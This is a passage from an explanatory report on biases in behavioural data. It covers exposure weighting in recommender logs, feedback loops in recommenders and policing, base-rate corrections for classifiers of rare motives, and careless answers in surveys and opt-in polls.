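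estimated rate = (1 / N) × Σ (click / p)

N is the number of users, p is each user's chance of seeing the item, and the sum covers everyone who saw it. The method works because a user with a one in ten chance of seeing the item appears in the log a tenth of the time, but her click then counts ten times, so on average she counts once.

The company can know each user's exact chance of seeing the item, because the system determines who sees it. But weighting by age could not correct the sample of volunteers, because people had chosen whether to take part.

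The correction fails when that chance is zero. If the system never shows the item to the 800 others, the log contains only the fans' 72 clicks. Weighting turns these into 80 clicks, or 8% of all users, but this estimate assumes that none of the others would click. Their click rate could be anything from 0% to 100%, so the overall rate could be anywhere from 8% to 88%. Collecting more data under the same rule would not narrow that range.

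When the chance of being shown an item is very small, the method is still right on average, but any single estimate is also likely to be far off. If the system shows the item to 1% of the others, about eight of them see it, and roughly two times in three none of them clicks, so the estimate is around 8%. If one does click, that click counts as 100 clicks and the estimate rises to around 18%.

When nobody recorded the chances, an analyst has to estimate them. If she puts the others' chance at 5% instead of 10%, their four clicks count as 80 and the estimate rises to 16%. If she assumes that everybody had the same 26% chance, she gets the uncorrected 29% again, so that figure also depends on an assumption about exposure.

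*Recommendations as Treatments* (Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2016) gives the general rule that an error in the assumed chance multiplies each person's contribution by the true chance divided by the assumed one. *Mitigating Popularity Bias in Recommendation with Global Listwise Learning and Progressive Bi-Weighting* (2026) blends individual estimates of these chances with an estimate for a whole collection. This can reduce the error, but it cannot replace a record of the true chances.

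Schnabel and colleagues compare recommending a film to giving a patient a drug. In both cases, researchers see the outcome only for people who received the treatment and want to know what would have happened to the rest. To test the weighting, they built a complete table of ratings for 944 users and 1,683 films, then hid about 95% of it. They hid low ratings more often than high ones because people seldom watch and rate films they expect to dislike.

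They then used the remaining ratings to judge several deliberately flawed models. One predicted five stars for some films that users had given one star. Another predicted five stars for the same number of four-star films, which is a far less serious mistake. Their true average errors were 0.102 and 0.026 stars respectively. On the visible ratings alone, the errors were 0.011 and 0.173, so the worse model looked about sixteen times more accurate, because those ratings included few of the one-star films it got wrong. Weighting gave the correct errors for both models.

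The researchers had set the chances themselves in that test, but had to estimate them when they tried the method on real data. They trained a model on over 300,000 ratings of songs that Yahoo users had picked for themselves, and tested it on ratings of songs drawn at random. Weighting cut the mean squared error from 1.89 to 0.99. In a mock online shop where 290 paid participants rated coats, it cut the error only from 1.20 to 1.09.

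The two datasets differ in many ways, but one likely reason for the larger gain is that the Yahoo estimates drew on a small set of ratings of randomly chosen songs. The coat estimates relied on facts about the shoppers and the coats, such as a shopper's age and whether the shop had promoted a coat.

### When a recommender trains on its own results

Exposure problems can grow when a company retrains a recommender on clicks that its earlier recommendations helped to produce. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) simulated this loop in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, using communities of 100 users with fixed tastes. In each round, every user picked one item, based partly on taste and partly on its rank in the recommendations. After ten rounds without a working recommender, they retrained several types of recommender in each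 of the next 90 rounds.

The researchers paired each user with the user whom the recommender rated as most similar, and counted the items the two had in common. They compared this overlap with the overlap under an ideal recommender with full information about everyone's tastes. With repeated retraining, every type except random recommendation made users' choices more alike than the ideal one did, without a matching gain in benefit to users. Users who benefited less generally had choices more like their partner's. When the researchers trained the recommenders only once, the effect was mild and soon faded.

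The simulated users' tastes never changed, but an analyst who saw only the log could conclude that their tastes were converging. Real people's tastes may also change with exposure, and *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) describes later models that allow for this. A log of increasingly similar choices could have either cause. The simulation shows that the loop can produce this pattern, but the size of the effect depends on assumptions, such as giving an item in second place only 57% of the pull it would have in first place.

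Luo and colleagues ran a field experiment on a platform with over 400 million daily users. In 2022, the platform had 28 celebrities record short videos telling viewers to go to sleep. For a randomly chosen tenth of its users, it ranked these videos higher between 1 and 5 a.m., stopping for each user once they had received one. In a sample of 200,000 users, half from this group and half from a control group, 18.5% of the first group received one of the videos, compared with 2.3% of the control group.

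The reminders were meant to reduce late-night use, but they increased it. During the campaign, late-night use was 14.75% higher in the group with the boosted videos than in the control group, and eight weeks later it was still 3.6% higher. The campaign directly changed at most one of the roughly 400 videos the average user gets each day.

Luo and colleagues think the recommender had been showing some users too little celebrity content for them to discover that they liked it. The reminders produced the missing data, and the recommender then adjusted those users' feeds. If this is right, the earlier logs understated these users' interest in celebrity videos.

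Random assignment makes the rise in use convincing, but the explanation for it is less certain. The feeds shifted towards related subjects, such as games and sports, and stayed that way after the campaign. But celebrity entertainment rose only from 2.03% to about 2.06% of recommended videos in the campaign week. That seems too little to explain a 15% rise in night-time use, even allowing for the many users who never got a reminder. Luo and colleagues also consider whether the reminders worked as advertisements for celebrity content. Users played a larger share of the videos they received in almost every category, which could mean that the recommendations were better or that users were more eager to watch.

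The loop can also distort a company's own experiments. Zheng and Zhao (2025), in *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments*, describe the problem at the games platform Roblox. When a company tries a new recommender on a small share of users, the new system usually trains on data that the old one shaped. Items that the new system favours may also reach too few users to become popular. The test can therefore underestimate how well the new system would do if everyone had it.

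Zheng and Zhao report that a new thumbnail format made no clear difference in tests, but improvements followed its launch. Changes to the ranking formula showed small gains in tests and consistently larger ones after launch. They give no figures, and other things may have changed between the tests and the launch, so this evidence is suggestive at best. The cleanest remedy they propose is to split users into equal-sized groups and train each version only on data from its own group, but they warn that this can be very expensive.

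Ordinary accuracy tests are unlikely to detect these problems. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025) points out that only recommended items receive feedback, and that companies use this feedback for testing as well as training. A model can therefore score well on these tests and still be wrong about items that users never saw.

### Reactions that leave no record

A reader who learns all she wants from a headline has no reason to click on it, so in a click log she looks the same as someone who found it dull. Dissatisfied users are hard to spot too, because many leave without complaining. The Chinese video app Kuaishou has buttons for reporting a video or asking not to see more like it. *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (2025) analyses data in which the average user watched 7,417 videos, but only about 29% of users gave such feedback even once. The other 71% probably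 disliked some of what they saw too.

Even a log of recommendations may not show what people saw. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) examines a news service that recorded the lists it generated for each user, but not whether each item reached the screen. If users never scrolled down to the item in half of the 260 "showings" in the earlier example, the click rate among people who saw it would be twice as high. The news log also omits the order of events within a day, so researchers cannot tell whether a reader found an article by searching before the service recommended it that day.

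### Drug arrests and drug use

Official records have a similar weakness, because police mostly record offences they witness or somebody reports. If two neighbourhoods each have 100 drug offences, and police patrol one heavily, they might record 20% of the offences there but only 2% in the other. The records would then show 20 offences in one and two in the other, a tenfold difference that comes entirely from policing. Dividing each count by its recording rate, 0.2 or 0.02, would restore the true numbers, but in practice nobody knows these rates.

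*To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016) used public health data as an outside check on police records in Oakland, California. Lum and Isaac combined a 2011 national survey of drug use with a model of the city's population to estimate how many drug users lived in each small area, a method Isaac describes in *Human in the Loop* (2018). Drug use appeared to be spread across the city, but recorded drug crime was concentrated around West Oakland and Fruitvale, where most residents were non-white and had low incomes.

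They then ran the police records through a published algorithm from PredPol, a company that sold crime-prediction software. The algorithm would have directed police to Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents. In a further simulation, they added a 20% chance each day that police would discover extra crime in the places the algorithm had flagged. Its predictions then concentrated more and more on those places.

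The comparison is good evidence that police records are a poor measure of who uses drugs. Changes in enforcement alone can alter these records enormously. Isaac cites research on New York, where arrests for possessing marijuana in public rose from 1,851 in 1994 to 39,212 in 2003 after police changed their strategy. A model trained on those arrests could easily infer, wrongly, that marijuana use had risen twentyfold.

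The Oakland estimates also have weaknesses. They come from a national survey, so they could miss an area where people use more drugs than similar people elsewhere, and they place drug crime where users live. HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, from the human rights research group where Lum and Isaac worked, defends this placement on the grounds that most drug use happens indoors and about 65% of the recorded incidents involved possession. But it concedes that dealing is less likely to happen near home. Part of the gap between the two maps may therefore reflect where people sell drugs. The police data also included reports that did not lead to an arrest, so the comparison is not strictly between arrests and drug use.

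The study provides much less evidence about how deployed software affects policing because, as The Markup (2021) notes, it did not use any predictions that police had actually received. In *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, PredPol told the news site Mic that the company does not predict drug crimes because police can enforce drug laws selectively. PredPol thus accepts the criticism of drug records but denies that it applies to its product. Isaac answers that journalists had found emails in which PredPol's lobbyist listed drug crime among the company's predictions.

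The loop should also be weaker for crimes that victims report, such as burglary, because those records depend less on patrols, though still a little. In one study that Isaac cites, a 10% increase in police officers per head was associated with a 1.54% increase in the rate at which people reported household thefts.

PredPol's founders later studied its use in Los Angeles and, according to The Markup, found that arrest rates for people of colour were about the same whether the software or human analysts chose the places to patrol. This suggests that the software was no worse than the analysts on this measure, but it does not show that either was unbiased, since both may have relied on the same kind of records.

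HRDAG argues that the feedback problem would exist even if the original records were perfectly representative, because sending more police to an area would produce more records from it. This is plausible for offences that police find by looking. However, the 20% in the simulation was an assumption, and the size of the effect in a real city could be quite different. The same concern applies to other records that depend on where officials look, such as findings of welfare fraud.

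### What a log must contain

To check for exposure problems, an analyst needs a record of every showing, including those that led to no action. Each entry should contain:

| Information | What it is for |
|---|---|
| The item, the alternatives beside it and any default setting | Establishing what the person could have chosen |
| The user and the exact time | Counting repeated showings to one person and confirming that the showing came before the click |
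| The position, and whether the item reached the screen | Separating items that people ignored from items they never saw |
| The probability that the system would show this item to this user in this position | Weighting the clicks |

When the system shows an item, it should save the probability of showing it, because that probability may be impossible to reconstruct after retraining. Chaney and colleagues recommend that companies at least record information about the recommender in use alongside users' behaviour.

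If the system always shows each user the ten items with the highest scores, every item has a probability of either one or zero of being shown. Even with a perfect log, weighting cannot recover anything about the items with zero probability, so the platform has to show some items at random.

Kuaishou did this for KuaiRand, a public dataset that includes randomly inserted videos. *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (2026) uses those videos to test predictions of what people will watch. But the viewing histories it feeds its models come from the ordinary recommended feed, so the random insertions solve only part of the problem.

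Only a small share of users needs to be included in random showings. With a million users in the same proportions as in the earlier example, showing the item to a random 1% would give an unweighted estimate of the overall click rate with a typical error of about 0.3 percentage points.

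## Correcting for rare motives and careless answers

Even when a log covers the right people and everything they saw, researchers still have to decide which entries are signs of the motive. They usually use a learned model or a questionnaire, and both produce errors. A few errors hardly matter if the motive is common, but they can outnumber the real cases if it is rare.

### Why most flags for a rare motive are wrong

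Suppose that 1% of 100,000 chatbot users are there mainly because they are lonely. A classifier reads everyone's messages. It catches 90% of the lonely users (its **sensitivity**) and clears 95% of the others (its **specificity**):

| | Users | Flagged | Cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lonely | 1,000 | 900 | 100 |
| Not lonely | 99,000 | 4,950 | 94,050 |
| All | 100,000 | 5,850 | 94,150 |

Only 900 of the 5,850 flags are correct, or 15%, a share called the **positive predictive value**. An analyst who treats every flagged user as lonely will report that 5.85% of users are lonely, almost six times the true figure. Anyone who reads the flagged messages to learn what lonely people talk about will mostly be reading messages from people who are not lonely.

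The positive predictive value (PPV) depends on the base rate as well as on the classifier:

PPV = s × p / (s × p + (1 − c) × (1 − p))

Here s is the sensitivity, c is the specificity and p is the base rate. If 20% of users were lonely, 82% of the same classifier's flags would be correct. Testing the classifier in a group where the motive is common, such as a support forum, will therefore make its flags look far more reliable than they are among ordinary users.

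Overall accuracy does not reveal the problem. This classifier classifies 95% of users correctly, but a program that never flagged anybody would be correct for 99%.

The same arithmetic applies to the finding that 1.9% of ChatGPT messages are about relationships and personal reflection, because a language model sorted the messages into categories. If the model wrongly put 1% of all other messages in this category, about half of the 1.9% would be errors. Any relationship messages it missed would make the estimate too low.

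### Correcting the count

Epidemiologists have the same problem with medical tests, and in 1978 Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction for it. The flagged share, A, consists of correct flags and false alarms:

A = s × p + (1 − c) × (1 − p)

Solving for p gives the **Rogan–Gladen correction**:

p = (A + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

In the example, this is (0.0585 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.0085 / 0.85 = 1%. The correction gives the number of lonely users but does not identify them, so it doesn't help with decisions about individuals.

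The corrected rate is also very sensitive to errors in the specificity. If the classifier clears only 94% of the users who are not lonely, it will flag 6,840 people, and an analyst who assumes it clears 95% will calculate a corrected rate of 2.2%, more than double the true rate. If it clears 96%, the corrected rate will be slightly below zero. An error in the sensitivity matters much less. If the classifier catches 80% of lonely users instead of 90%, the corrected rate falls only to 0.9%.

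Measuring specificity precisely enough is hard. A test on 1,000 people known not to be lonely has a typical error of 0.7 percentage points. This becomes an error of 0.8 points in the corrected rate, which is almost as large as the rate itself. Getting the corrected rate right to within 0.2 points would take about 65,000 such people. They would also have to resemble the population, because a classifier that rarely mislabels programmers as lonely may often mislabel people who write sad fiction.

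Checking a random sample of flagged users usually takes less work. The true rate equals the share of users flagged times the positive predictive value, divided by the sensitivity. If interviewers followed up 400 flagged users and could recognise the motive, they would find that about 62 were lonely, and the estimated rate would have a 95% range of roughly 0.8% to 1.2%. Finding out how many cases the classifier misses still takes many interviews, because a random check of 1,000 cleared users would find only about one lonely person.

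### Scores learned from balanced data

Developers often train a classifier on equal numbers of people with and without a rare motive, so that it has enough examples of both. The scores then reflect a base rate of 50%, so they aren't valid probabilities for the population.

A score of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1 that a user is lonely. The odds in the training data started at 1 to 1, so this user's messages multiplied them by four. In the population, the odds start at 1 to 99. Multiplying by four gives 4 to 99, a probability of about 4%. A user would need a score of 0.99 to have an even chance of being lonely.

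This conversion assumes that the score was accurate in the training data, so that 80% of the people there who scored 0.8 were lonely. It also assumes **prior shift**, which means that the training data and the population differ only in their proportion of lonely people. Lonely people must show the same patterns of behaviour in both, and so must people who aren't lonely.

The prior shift assumption often fails because of how developers find their examples. If the lonely users come from a support forum and the others from a programming forum, the model can score well by telling the forums apart. But the population also includes people who write about grief or divorce without being lonely. They write like the support forum's members, and the training data had nobody like them among the users who weren't lonely, so adjusting the odds can't fix the problem. A developer can detect it by holding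 out a random sample of ordinary users for testing. Among those with a corrected probability of 4%, about 4% should turn out to be lonely.

### OpenAI's estimate of suicidal planning

In October 2025 OpenAI published estimates of this kind in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*. In a given week, it estimated, around 0.15% of active users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With about 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people. OpenAI warned that these conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement can change the numbers significantly.

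The warning is justified. If the detection method wrongly flagged one in 1,000 of the other users, false alarms would account for 0.1%, or two thirds of the estimate. At one in 10,000, they would account for only a fifteenth. Anyone relying on the 0.15% therefore needs to know a false alarm rate that is a tiny fraction of a percent.

Counting people rather than messages makes this harder. Someone who sends 25 messages a week, roughly the average for ChatGPT users in mid-2025, gives a detector 25 chances to make a mistake. If it judged each message separately and wrongly flagged one in 10,000, it would wrongly flag 0.25% of such users each week, more than the entire estimate. Checking each flagged conversation again would remove many of these errors.

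The estimate could also be too low as a count of people at risk, because someone may be planning suicide and use ChatGPT only for homework. OpenAI carefully describes what the conversations contain, not what the users intend. It also estimated that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, but the two figures aren't comparable because this one uses a broader definition and a different unit.

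### How careless answers look like symptoms

A survey can avoid classifier errors by asking people directly, but some will answer without reading the questions. This **careless responding** can create false findings, although researchers often treat it as random noise that a larger sample will average out. Zorowitz, Solis and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Inattentive responding can induce spurious associations between task behaviour and symptom measures*.

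They recruited 386 people from two websites where people do small jobs for pay. Participants answered questionnaires about their mental health and then played a fishing game, in which they had to learn by trial and error which of three beaches most often yielded a fish. The best beach changed every 15 turns. The questionnaires also included some questions with answers that are impossible or extremely unlikely to be true, in the style of "I competed in the 1917 Summer Olympic Games".

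On these questions, 85 people (22%) gave at least one such answer. Only 26 people (7%) did no better than chance in the game. The game paid a bonus for good performance and the questionnaires did not, which may be why people tried harder at it.

The people who failed the survey checks reported many more symptoms on some questionnaires but not on others:

| Questionnaire | Average score, passed checks | Average score, failed checks | Above clinical cut-off, everyone | Above clinical cut-off, after screening |
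|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypomania (abnormally high energy and mood) | 3.9 | 10.2 | 13.0% | 4.0% |
| Depression | 4.8 | 10.7 | 17.4% | 9.3% |
| Anxiety | 4.9 | 9.7 | 25.9% | 17.3% |
| Inability to feel pleasure | 8.0 | 10.8 | 17.9% | 14.6% |
| Worry | 4.8 | 6.7 | 7.3% | 7.0% |
| Sensitivity to punishment | 7.7 | 7.9 | no cut-off | no cut-off |
| Sensitivity to reward | 15.7 | 16.2 | no cut-off | no cut-off |

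The hypomania questionnaire has seven questions, each scored from 0 to 3. Someone who answers at random will score 10.5 on average, and the careless group averaged 10.2. Attentive people scored far lower because few of them have these symptoms, so random answers look like illness. If the symptoms were common enough for attentive people to average 10.5 too, the careless group would not have stood out.

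About 50 of the 386 people scored above the hypomania cut-off, but about 38 of those had failed a check and probably weren't paying attention. Screening out everyone who failed a check brought the hypomania rate close to the 5% that other studies find in the general population over a year. The anxiety rate stayed well above its usual 5%. Zorowitz and colleagues suspect the pandemic was the reason, since they collected the data in mid-2020.

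The last two rows of the table show that lopsided scores alone don't predict how much careless people will differ from the rest. Scores for sensitivity to punishment were almost as lopsided as those for hypomania, with most people near the low end, but the careless group hardly differed from the others. Careless people in this sample favoured the right-hand side of the scale rather than picking evenly among the answers, and the hypomania, depression and anxiety questionnaires put their severest answers on that side.

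### Which correlations vanished

Before any screening for careless answers, hypomania, depression and anxiety scores each correlated with almost every measure of how people played the game. A simple explanation is that some people filled in the questionnaires and played the game carelessly, which raised their symptom scores and made them play worse. A researcher who overlooked this could easily have read the correlations as a finding about motives, for example that depressed people care less about winning rewards.

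Removing the 7% who played at chance level changed little. Removing the 22% who failed the survey checks eliminated the correlations between depression and game performance, and many of those involving anxiety. Removing the same number of people at random left most of the correlations in place, so the smaller sample alone doesn't explain the difference.

Some links remained after screening. People with higher anxiety scores were still more likely to switch beaches after a failure, and they learned faster from bad outcomes. Both results match earlier research.

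Larger samples make these false findings more common. Suppose carelessness produces a correlation of 0.12 between two variables that have no real connection. In a sample of 100 people, that correlation will pass the usual significance test about 22% of the time. With 400 people it will pass 67% of the time, and with 1,600 people almost always. Without the carelessness, the figure would be 5% at every sample size. Adding participants reduces random error but not the bias, so the test becomes more likely to detect the bias. In their own data, Zorowitz and colleagues found that false positives increased with sample size unless only about 5% of participants were careless.

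Zorowitz and colleagues repeated the study with 393 people, a harder game and different questionnaires, after both websites had improved their quality controls. This time 14% failed the survey checks. Careless people again scored too high on rare symptoms, and the false correlations returned. However, removing people who played badly was now enough to eliminate those correlations. The researchers do not know when this will work, so they recommend checking both the task and the questionnaires for carelessness. Of 49 recent online studies they reviewed, 80% had checked the task but only 39% had checked the questionnaires.

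The same problem appeared in a study of 1,002 people that the NOMIS Foundation describes. Removing 82 careless participants greatly weakened many apparent links between reasoning errors and delusion-like beliefs, and eliminated some of them. A model can also learn the carelessness itself, as some models of risky choice appear to have done.

Screening out careless answers may remove the people a study is about, because illness may cause carelessness. Someone with severe depression, for example, might struggle to concentrate on a long questionnaire. Zorowitz and colleagues tested this with patients whose depression had been confirmed by interview. The patients failed checks in 10 of 45 sessions (22%), and healthy volunteers in 6 of 20 (30%). This is mild evidence that depression does not explain the failures, though the numbers are very small. The healthy volunteers, who were recruited through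 a research centre, also failed at least as often as anonymous online workers, so either carelessness is common everywhere or the checks flag some people who are answering in good faith.

High symptom rates do not prove carelessness either. Ichijo, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Failure to account for psychiatric symptoms*, compared over 43,000 people who had volunteered for psychology research before the pandemic with national samples. Of the volunteers, 69% had average or high well-being, compared with 80% and 84% in two national health surveys in England. People who volunteer for such research may really be less happy than others. If so, the difference is selection bias, and even a perfect attention check would not remove it.

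### Confidence and compulsive behaviour

It is hard to tell how much of a finding is real, as the current dispute over psychiatric symptoms and confidence shows. Several large online studies have reported that people with more compulsive behaviour and intrusive thoughts are more confident in their decisions, while people with more anxiety and depression are less confident. The result for compulsive behaviour is surprising because patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) tend to doubt themselves.

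Sarna, Dar and Mazor (2026), in *Biased and inattentive responding contribute to apparent metacognitive biases in mental health*, suggest that much of the link between symptom scores and confidence comes from how people fill in forms. People who answer carelessly seem to have rare symptoms, and they also report high confidence. Some people also tend to pick high ratings whatever the question, a habit called **acquiescence**, which would raise both their symptom scores and their confidence ratings.

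Questionnaires that ask about the same thing in opposite ways can test for acquiescence, the tendency to pick high numbers whatever the question. An anxiety questionnaire might include both "I feel nervous and restless" and "I feel pleasant", with the second scored in reverse. If anxiety affects confidence, both items should correlate with confidence in the same direction after the reversal. If people are just picking high numbers, the correlations should have opposite signs. In three existing datasets, the average correlations were 0.13, 0.03 and 0.02 for ordinary items, and −0.04, −0.09 and −0.08 for reversed ones. These correlations are small, but they fit the pattern acquiescence would produce.

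In a new experiment, Sarna and colleagues had people judge which of two boxes contained more dots and rate their confidence. Participants then completed questionnaires with four trap items, such as one about rearranging the furniture for the arrival of magical beans. To measure acquiescence, the researchers also had them rate statements unrelated to mental health, such as "I believe there are relatively few different breeds of cats".

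In the full sample of 190, the correlation between OCD symptoms and confidence was 0.28. It fell to 0.16 without the people who failed a trap item, and to 0.11 after a further adjustment for acquiescence. The task may partly explain the drop, because it became easier for people who did badly. Careless people therefore faced easier choices and could reasonably feel more confident.

Careless answers distorted the depression questionnaire much less. Careless and attentive people had nearly the same average scores (41.1 and 40.6), because most of its symptoms are fairly common. Half its items are reversed, so the tendency to agree with any statement cancelled out. Its weak correlation with confidence was −0.11 before the corrections and −0.13 after. The correlation wasn't statistically significant in this small sample, but Sarna and colleagues think the link between anxiety or depression and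 lower confidence is most likely real.

In 2025, Gillan and colleagues replied to an earlier version of the paper. In *Metacognitive biases in mental health are not explained away by acquiescence*, they argue that its claims do not hold in newer datasets with fewer careless answers, and that the new experiment was too small and left out important variables. When they correct for this, they find that mental health symptoms are still linked to confidence, even in Sarna and colleagues' data.

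The two sides disagree less than the titles suggest. The earlier version said that response biases "drive" the apparent links, while the published title says that they "contribute" to them. After the corrections, the 95% range for the OCD correlation runs from −0.05 to 0.27, so most of the original link could still be real. Looking for the link in datasets with fewer careless answers is a better test than statistical adjustment. If the link is equally strong there, carelessness cannot be its main cause. Sarna and colleagues point out, however, that an imperfect correction leaves some bias behind, which will become statistically significant again in a larger sample.

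Trap items are imperfect detectors too. One item identified 11% of the sample as careless, two identified 18%, three 21% and four 24%. Sarna and colleagues found that these figures fit a model in which 28% of people were careless and each item caught 39% of them. By that estimate, a single trap item misses about 60% of careless people, and four miss roughly one in seven.

### Inflated rare attitudes in opt-in polls

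Careless answers also affect polls, especially **opt-in polls**, which recruit people through advertisements and email lists and often pay them. In December 2023 a poll reported that 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that "the Holocaust is a myth". The poll, by *The Economist* and the polling company YouGov, made international news, according to Undark's *Survey Trolls, Opt-In Polls, and the New Era of Survey Science* (2024).

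Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* (2024) describes an attempt to repeat the finding. Pew put the identically worded question to a panel it had recruited by post from randomly chosen addresses. Among adults under 30, 3% agreed, the same share as in every other age group. In the same panel, 23% of adults under 30 opposed legal abortion, compared with 48% in the opt-in poll.

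A moderate number of insincere answers could produce a gap this large. Suppose that 3% of sincere respondents agree with a statement and that insincere ones agree 80% of the time. If 22% of respondents are insincere, the poll will report 20% agreement. If half of sincere respondents agreed instead, the same insincere answers would raise the reported figure only from 50% to 57%. This is why opt-in polls can do reasonably well on elections and still be badly wrong about rare beliefs.

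A fifth or more is a plausible share for this age group. In an earlier opt-in survey by Pew, 12% of respondents who said they were under 30 also claimed a licence to operate a nuclear submarine, as did 24% of those who said they were Hispanic. Many of these people are probably neither young nor Hispanic, and may claim to be in order to qualify for more surveys. An analyst who took their answers at face value would attribute their behaviour to groups they don't belong to.

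Pew did not show directly that insincere answers caused the whole gap, since the two polls also reached different people. Pew also criticised the question, because some people agree with any statement they are unsure about and the word "myth" is ambiguous. But the pattern fits Pew's earlier studies well. Some differences between age groups remained with the better method, and young adults were still less likely than older ones to say that Israel has a right to exist.

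The dispute over political violence is less settled. Surveys had suggested that between 8% and 40% of Americans support politically motivated violence. Westwood, Grimmer and colleagues (2022) argue in *Current research overstates American support for political violence* that these figures are far too high. *Many people hugely overstate Americans' support for political violence*, which introduces an interview with Westwood, quotes their main comparison between existing estimates of 18.5% and a median of 2.9% in their own studies.

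Part of the difference comes from how researchers scored the answers. According to UC Santa Barbara's *A Threat Reconsidered*, earlier surveys offered no "don't know" option and counted four of the five possible answers as accepting violence. Someone who picks at random would count as a supporter 80% of the time. If true support were 2.9%, one respondent in five answering at random would raise the reported figure to about 18%. Westwood and colleagues also asked about specific acts instead of "violence" in general, so careless answers alone don't explain the fall from 18.5% to 2.9%.

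In *A holistic view of conditional American support for political violence* (2022), Kalmoe and Mason object to how Westwood and colleagues identified inattentive people. Respondents read a passage of about 100 words describing an act of violence and then had to name the state where it happened. Kalmoe and Mason argue that aggressive people are more likely both to miss such a detail and to support violence, so removing everyone who got the state wrong would remove sincere supporters. They add that Westwood and colleagues' own appendix has some of the states wrong.

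This is a good objection to that particular check, though Kalmoe and Mason don't estimate how many sincere people it removed. They accept that researchers should discard truly inattentive respondents. A question with an impossible answer would be a fairer check, because a sincere person who misses a detail in a passage would still know they hadn't received a medal in 1917.

Kalmoe and Mason also doubt that there is a single correct level of support for violence. The share of violent answers in their surveys ranged from 1%, who reported being physically aggressive in politics themselves, to 80%, who approved of the violence of the American Revolution. So when pollsters ask whether violence is ever justified, many of the people who say yes will be thinking of the Revolution.

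More recent work also suggests that current support for political violence is low. *Do Americans Really Support Political Violence?* (2025), from Ohio State University's democracy institute, IDEA, reports on a survey that used AI to ask follow-up questions. The survey found far fewer supporters than recent polls, such as one in which 24% of people said that violence is justified in some instances.

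### What screening can and cannot fix

In *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, Mercer (2026) compared three methods of screening out bogus respondents, using a Pew survey of 11,114 opt-in respondents conducted just after the 2024 US presidential election. The first used trap questions, such as whether people had visited the International Space Station (10% said yes) or used Fizzypress, a social network Pew had made up (6%). The second used a commercial service that tests people before a survey starts. The third kept only people whose names and addresses matched a national file of voters.

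| | No screening | Trap questions | Commercial service | Voter file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents removed | 0% | 18% | 48% | 64% |
| Said "yes" to at least 10 of 15 yes/no questions | 7% | 1% | 2% | 12% |
| Average advantage of an answer listed first | 7 points | 3 points | 4 points | 9 points |
| Kamala Harris's lead over Donald Trump | 0 points | 3 points | 6 points | 7 points |

The trap questions did about as well as the commercial service while removing far fewer people. Some of the drop in yes-saying is automatic, because the traps catch people who say yes. The traps also cut the advantage of answers listed first by more than half, which is a more independent test.

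Matching respondents to the voter file made the data worse. It removed the roughly half of respondents who declined to give their name and address, but only 3% of them said yes to ten or more questions, compared with 12% of those who agreed to give their details. Wanting privacy was a sign of sincerity. Some insincere respondents also gave details that matched a real voter, possibly someone else.

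None of these methods catches every careless respondent. Online workers discuss well-known trap questions on forums, so Zorowitz and colleagues advise against the common instruction to select a particular answer, and Sarna and colleagues recommend writing new items for each study. In Pew's survey, a language model classed about 1% of the open-ended answers as probably written by AI. Those answers had an easily spotted style, so the model may have missed subtler ones, and the figure dates from 2024, so it may be out of date. Any check will miss some careless people and flag some careful ones, so it is sensible to report each result with and without the people who failed, and to treat a finding that depends on them as unproven.

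Mercer's election figures also show why a formula cannot correct an estimate just by subtracting the insincere answers. Before screening, Harris and Trump were tied at 48%, which was right for Harris and two points too low for Trump. All three screening methods moved the estimate further from the election result. The sincere respondents in the sample leaned towards Harris, and the insincere ones had been offsetting this by saying they had voted for Trump.

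They favoured Trump whether his name came first or second, so they were not picking at random. In an earlier survey about the 2020 election, people who said yes to almost everything claimed to have voted for Joe Biden by margins of 34 to 51 points. Mercer's explanation is that many of them name the winner. A correction that assumed random answers would have failed in both years. A poll that matched the true result would have done so partly because two errors cancelled by chance.

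## Checking what the trained model picked up

Careless answers, uneven exposure and unusual volunteers can all affect what a model learns, and testing its accuracy on more data from the same source will not reveal these effects. The clearest example comes from research on how people choose between gambles.

### A theory of choice from online workers

Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues used neural networks to search for a better theory of risky choice in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making* (2021). They recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and had them choose one gambling machine from each of several pairs. In an example that *SimBench* (2025) reproduces, machine A pays $26 with a 95% chance and otherwise loses $1. Machine B pays $21 with a 95% chance and otherwise pays $23. The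 average payoff is $24.65 for A and $21.10 for B. A theory of risky choice predicts what share of people will pick A.

The study used 9,831 such pairs, over 30 times as many as the largest earlier dataset. They come from choices13k, a collection with about 16 participants per pair according to *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (2019).

Most theories assign each gamble a value, V, and predict that people will usually choose the gamble with the higher value:

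V = Σ u(x) × w(p)

Here x is a possible payoff and p is its probability. The function u describes how much people care about an amount of money, and w describes how much weight they give to a probability. If u(x) = x and w(p) = p, then V is just the average payoff. Theorists usually propose a formula for each curve. Peterson and colleagues had neural networks learn the curves from the data, and then removed the theory's restrictions step by step:

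| Model | What it allows | Pairs where it predicts the majority's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | A learned curve for money | 81.4% |
| Prospect theory | Learned curves for money and for probability | 82.3% |
| Mixture of theories | Two curves of each kind, in a blend that depends on the pair | 84.2% |
| Unconstrained network | Any relationship between the two gambles and the choice | 84.8% |

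They proposed the mixture as their new theory because it is almost as accurate as the unconstrained network and its parts are easy to inspect. One of its curves for money shows loss aversion, meaning that a loss counts for more than an equal gain. But according to the instructions in *SimBench*, a negative result set the worker's bonus to zero, so nobody could lose money. The curve therefore shows how people react to a minus sign on the screen, and may not show how they would feel about a real loss.

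### What happened on laboratory data

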